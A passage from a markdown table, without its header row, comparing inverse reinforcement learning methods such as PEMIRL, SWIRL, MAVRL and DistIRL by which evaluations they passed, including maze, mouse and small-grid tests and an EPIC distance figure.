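| PEMIRL | – | – | Passed in a maze, partly with a robot | – | – |
| SWIRL | – | – | – | Passed (mice) | Not applicable |
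| MAVRL | EPIC distance of 0.48 on one grid | Passed | Mostly passed | – | – |
| DistIRL | Passed on a small grid | – | – | – | – |
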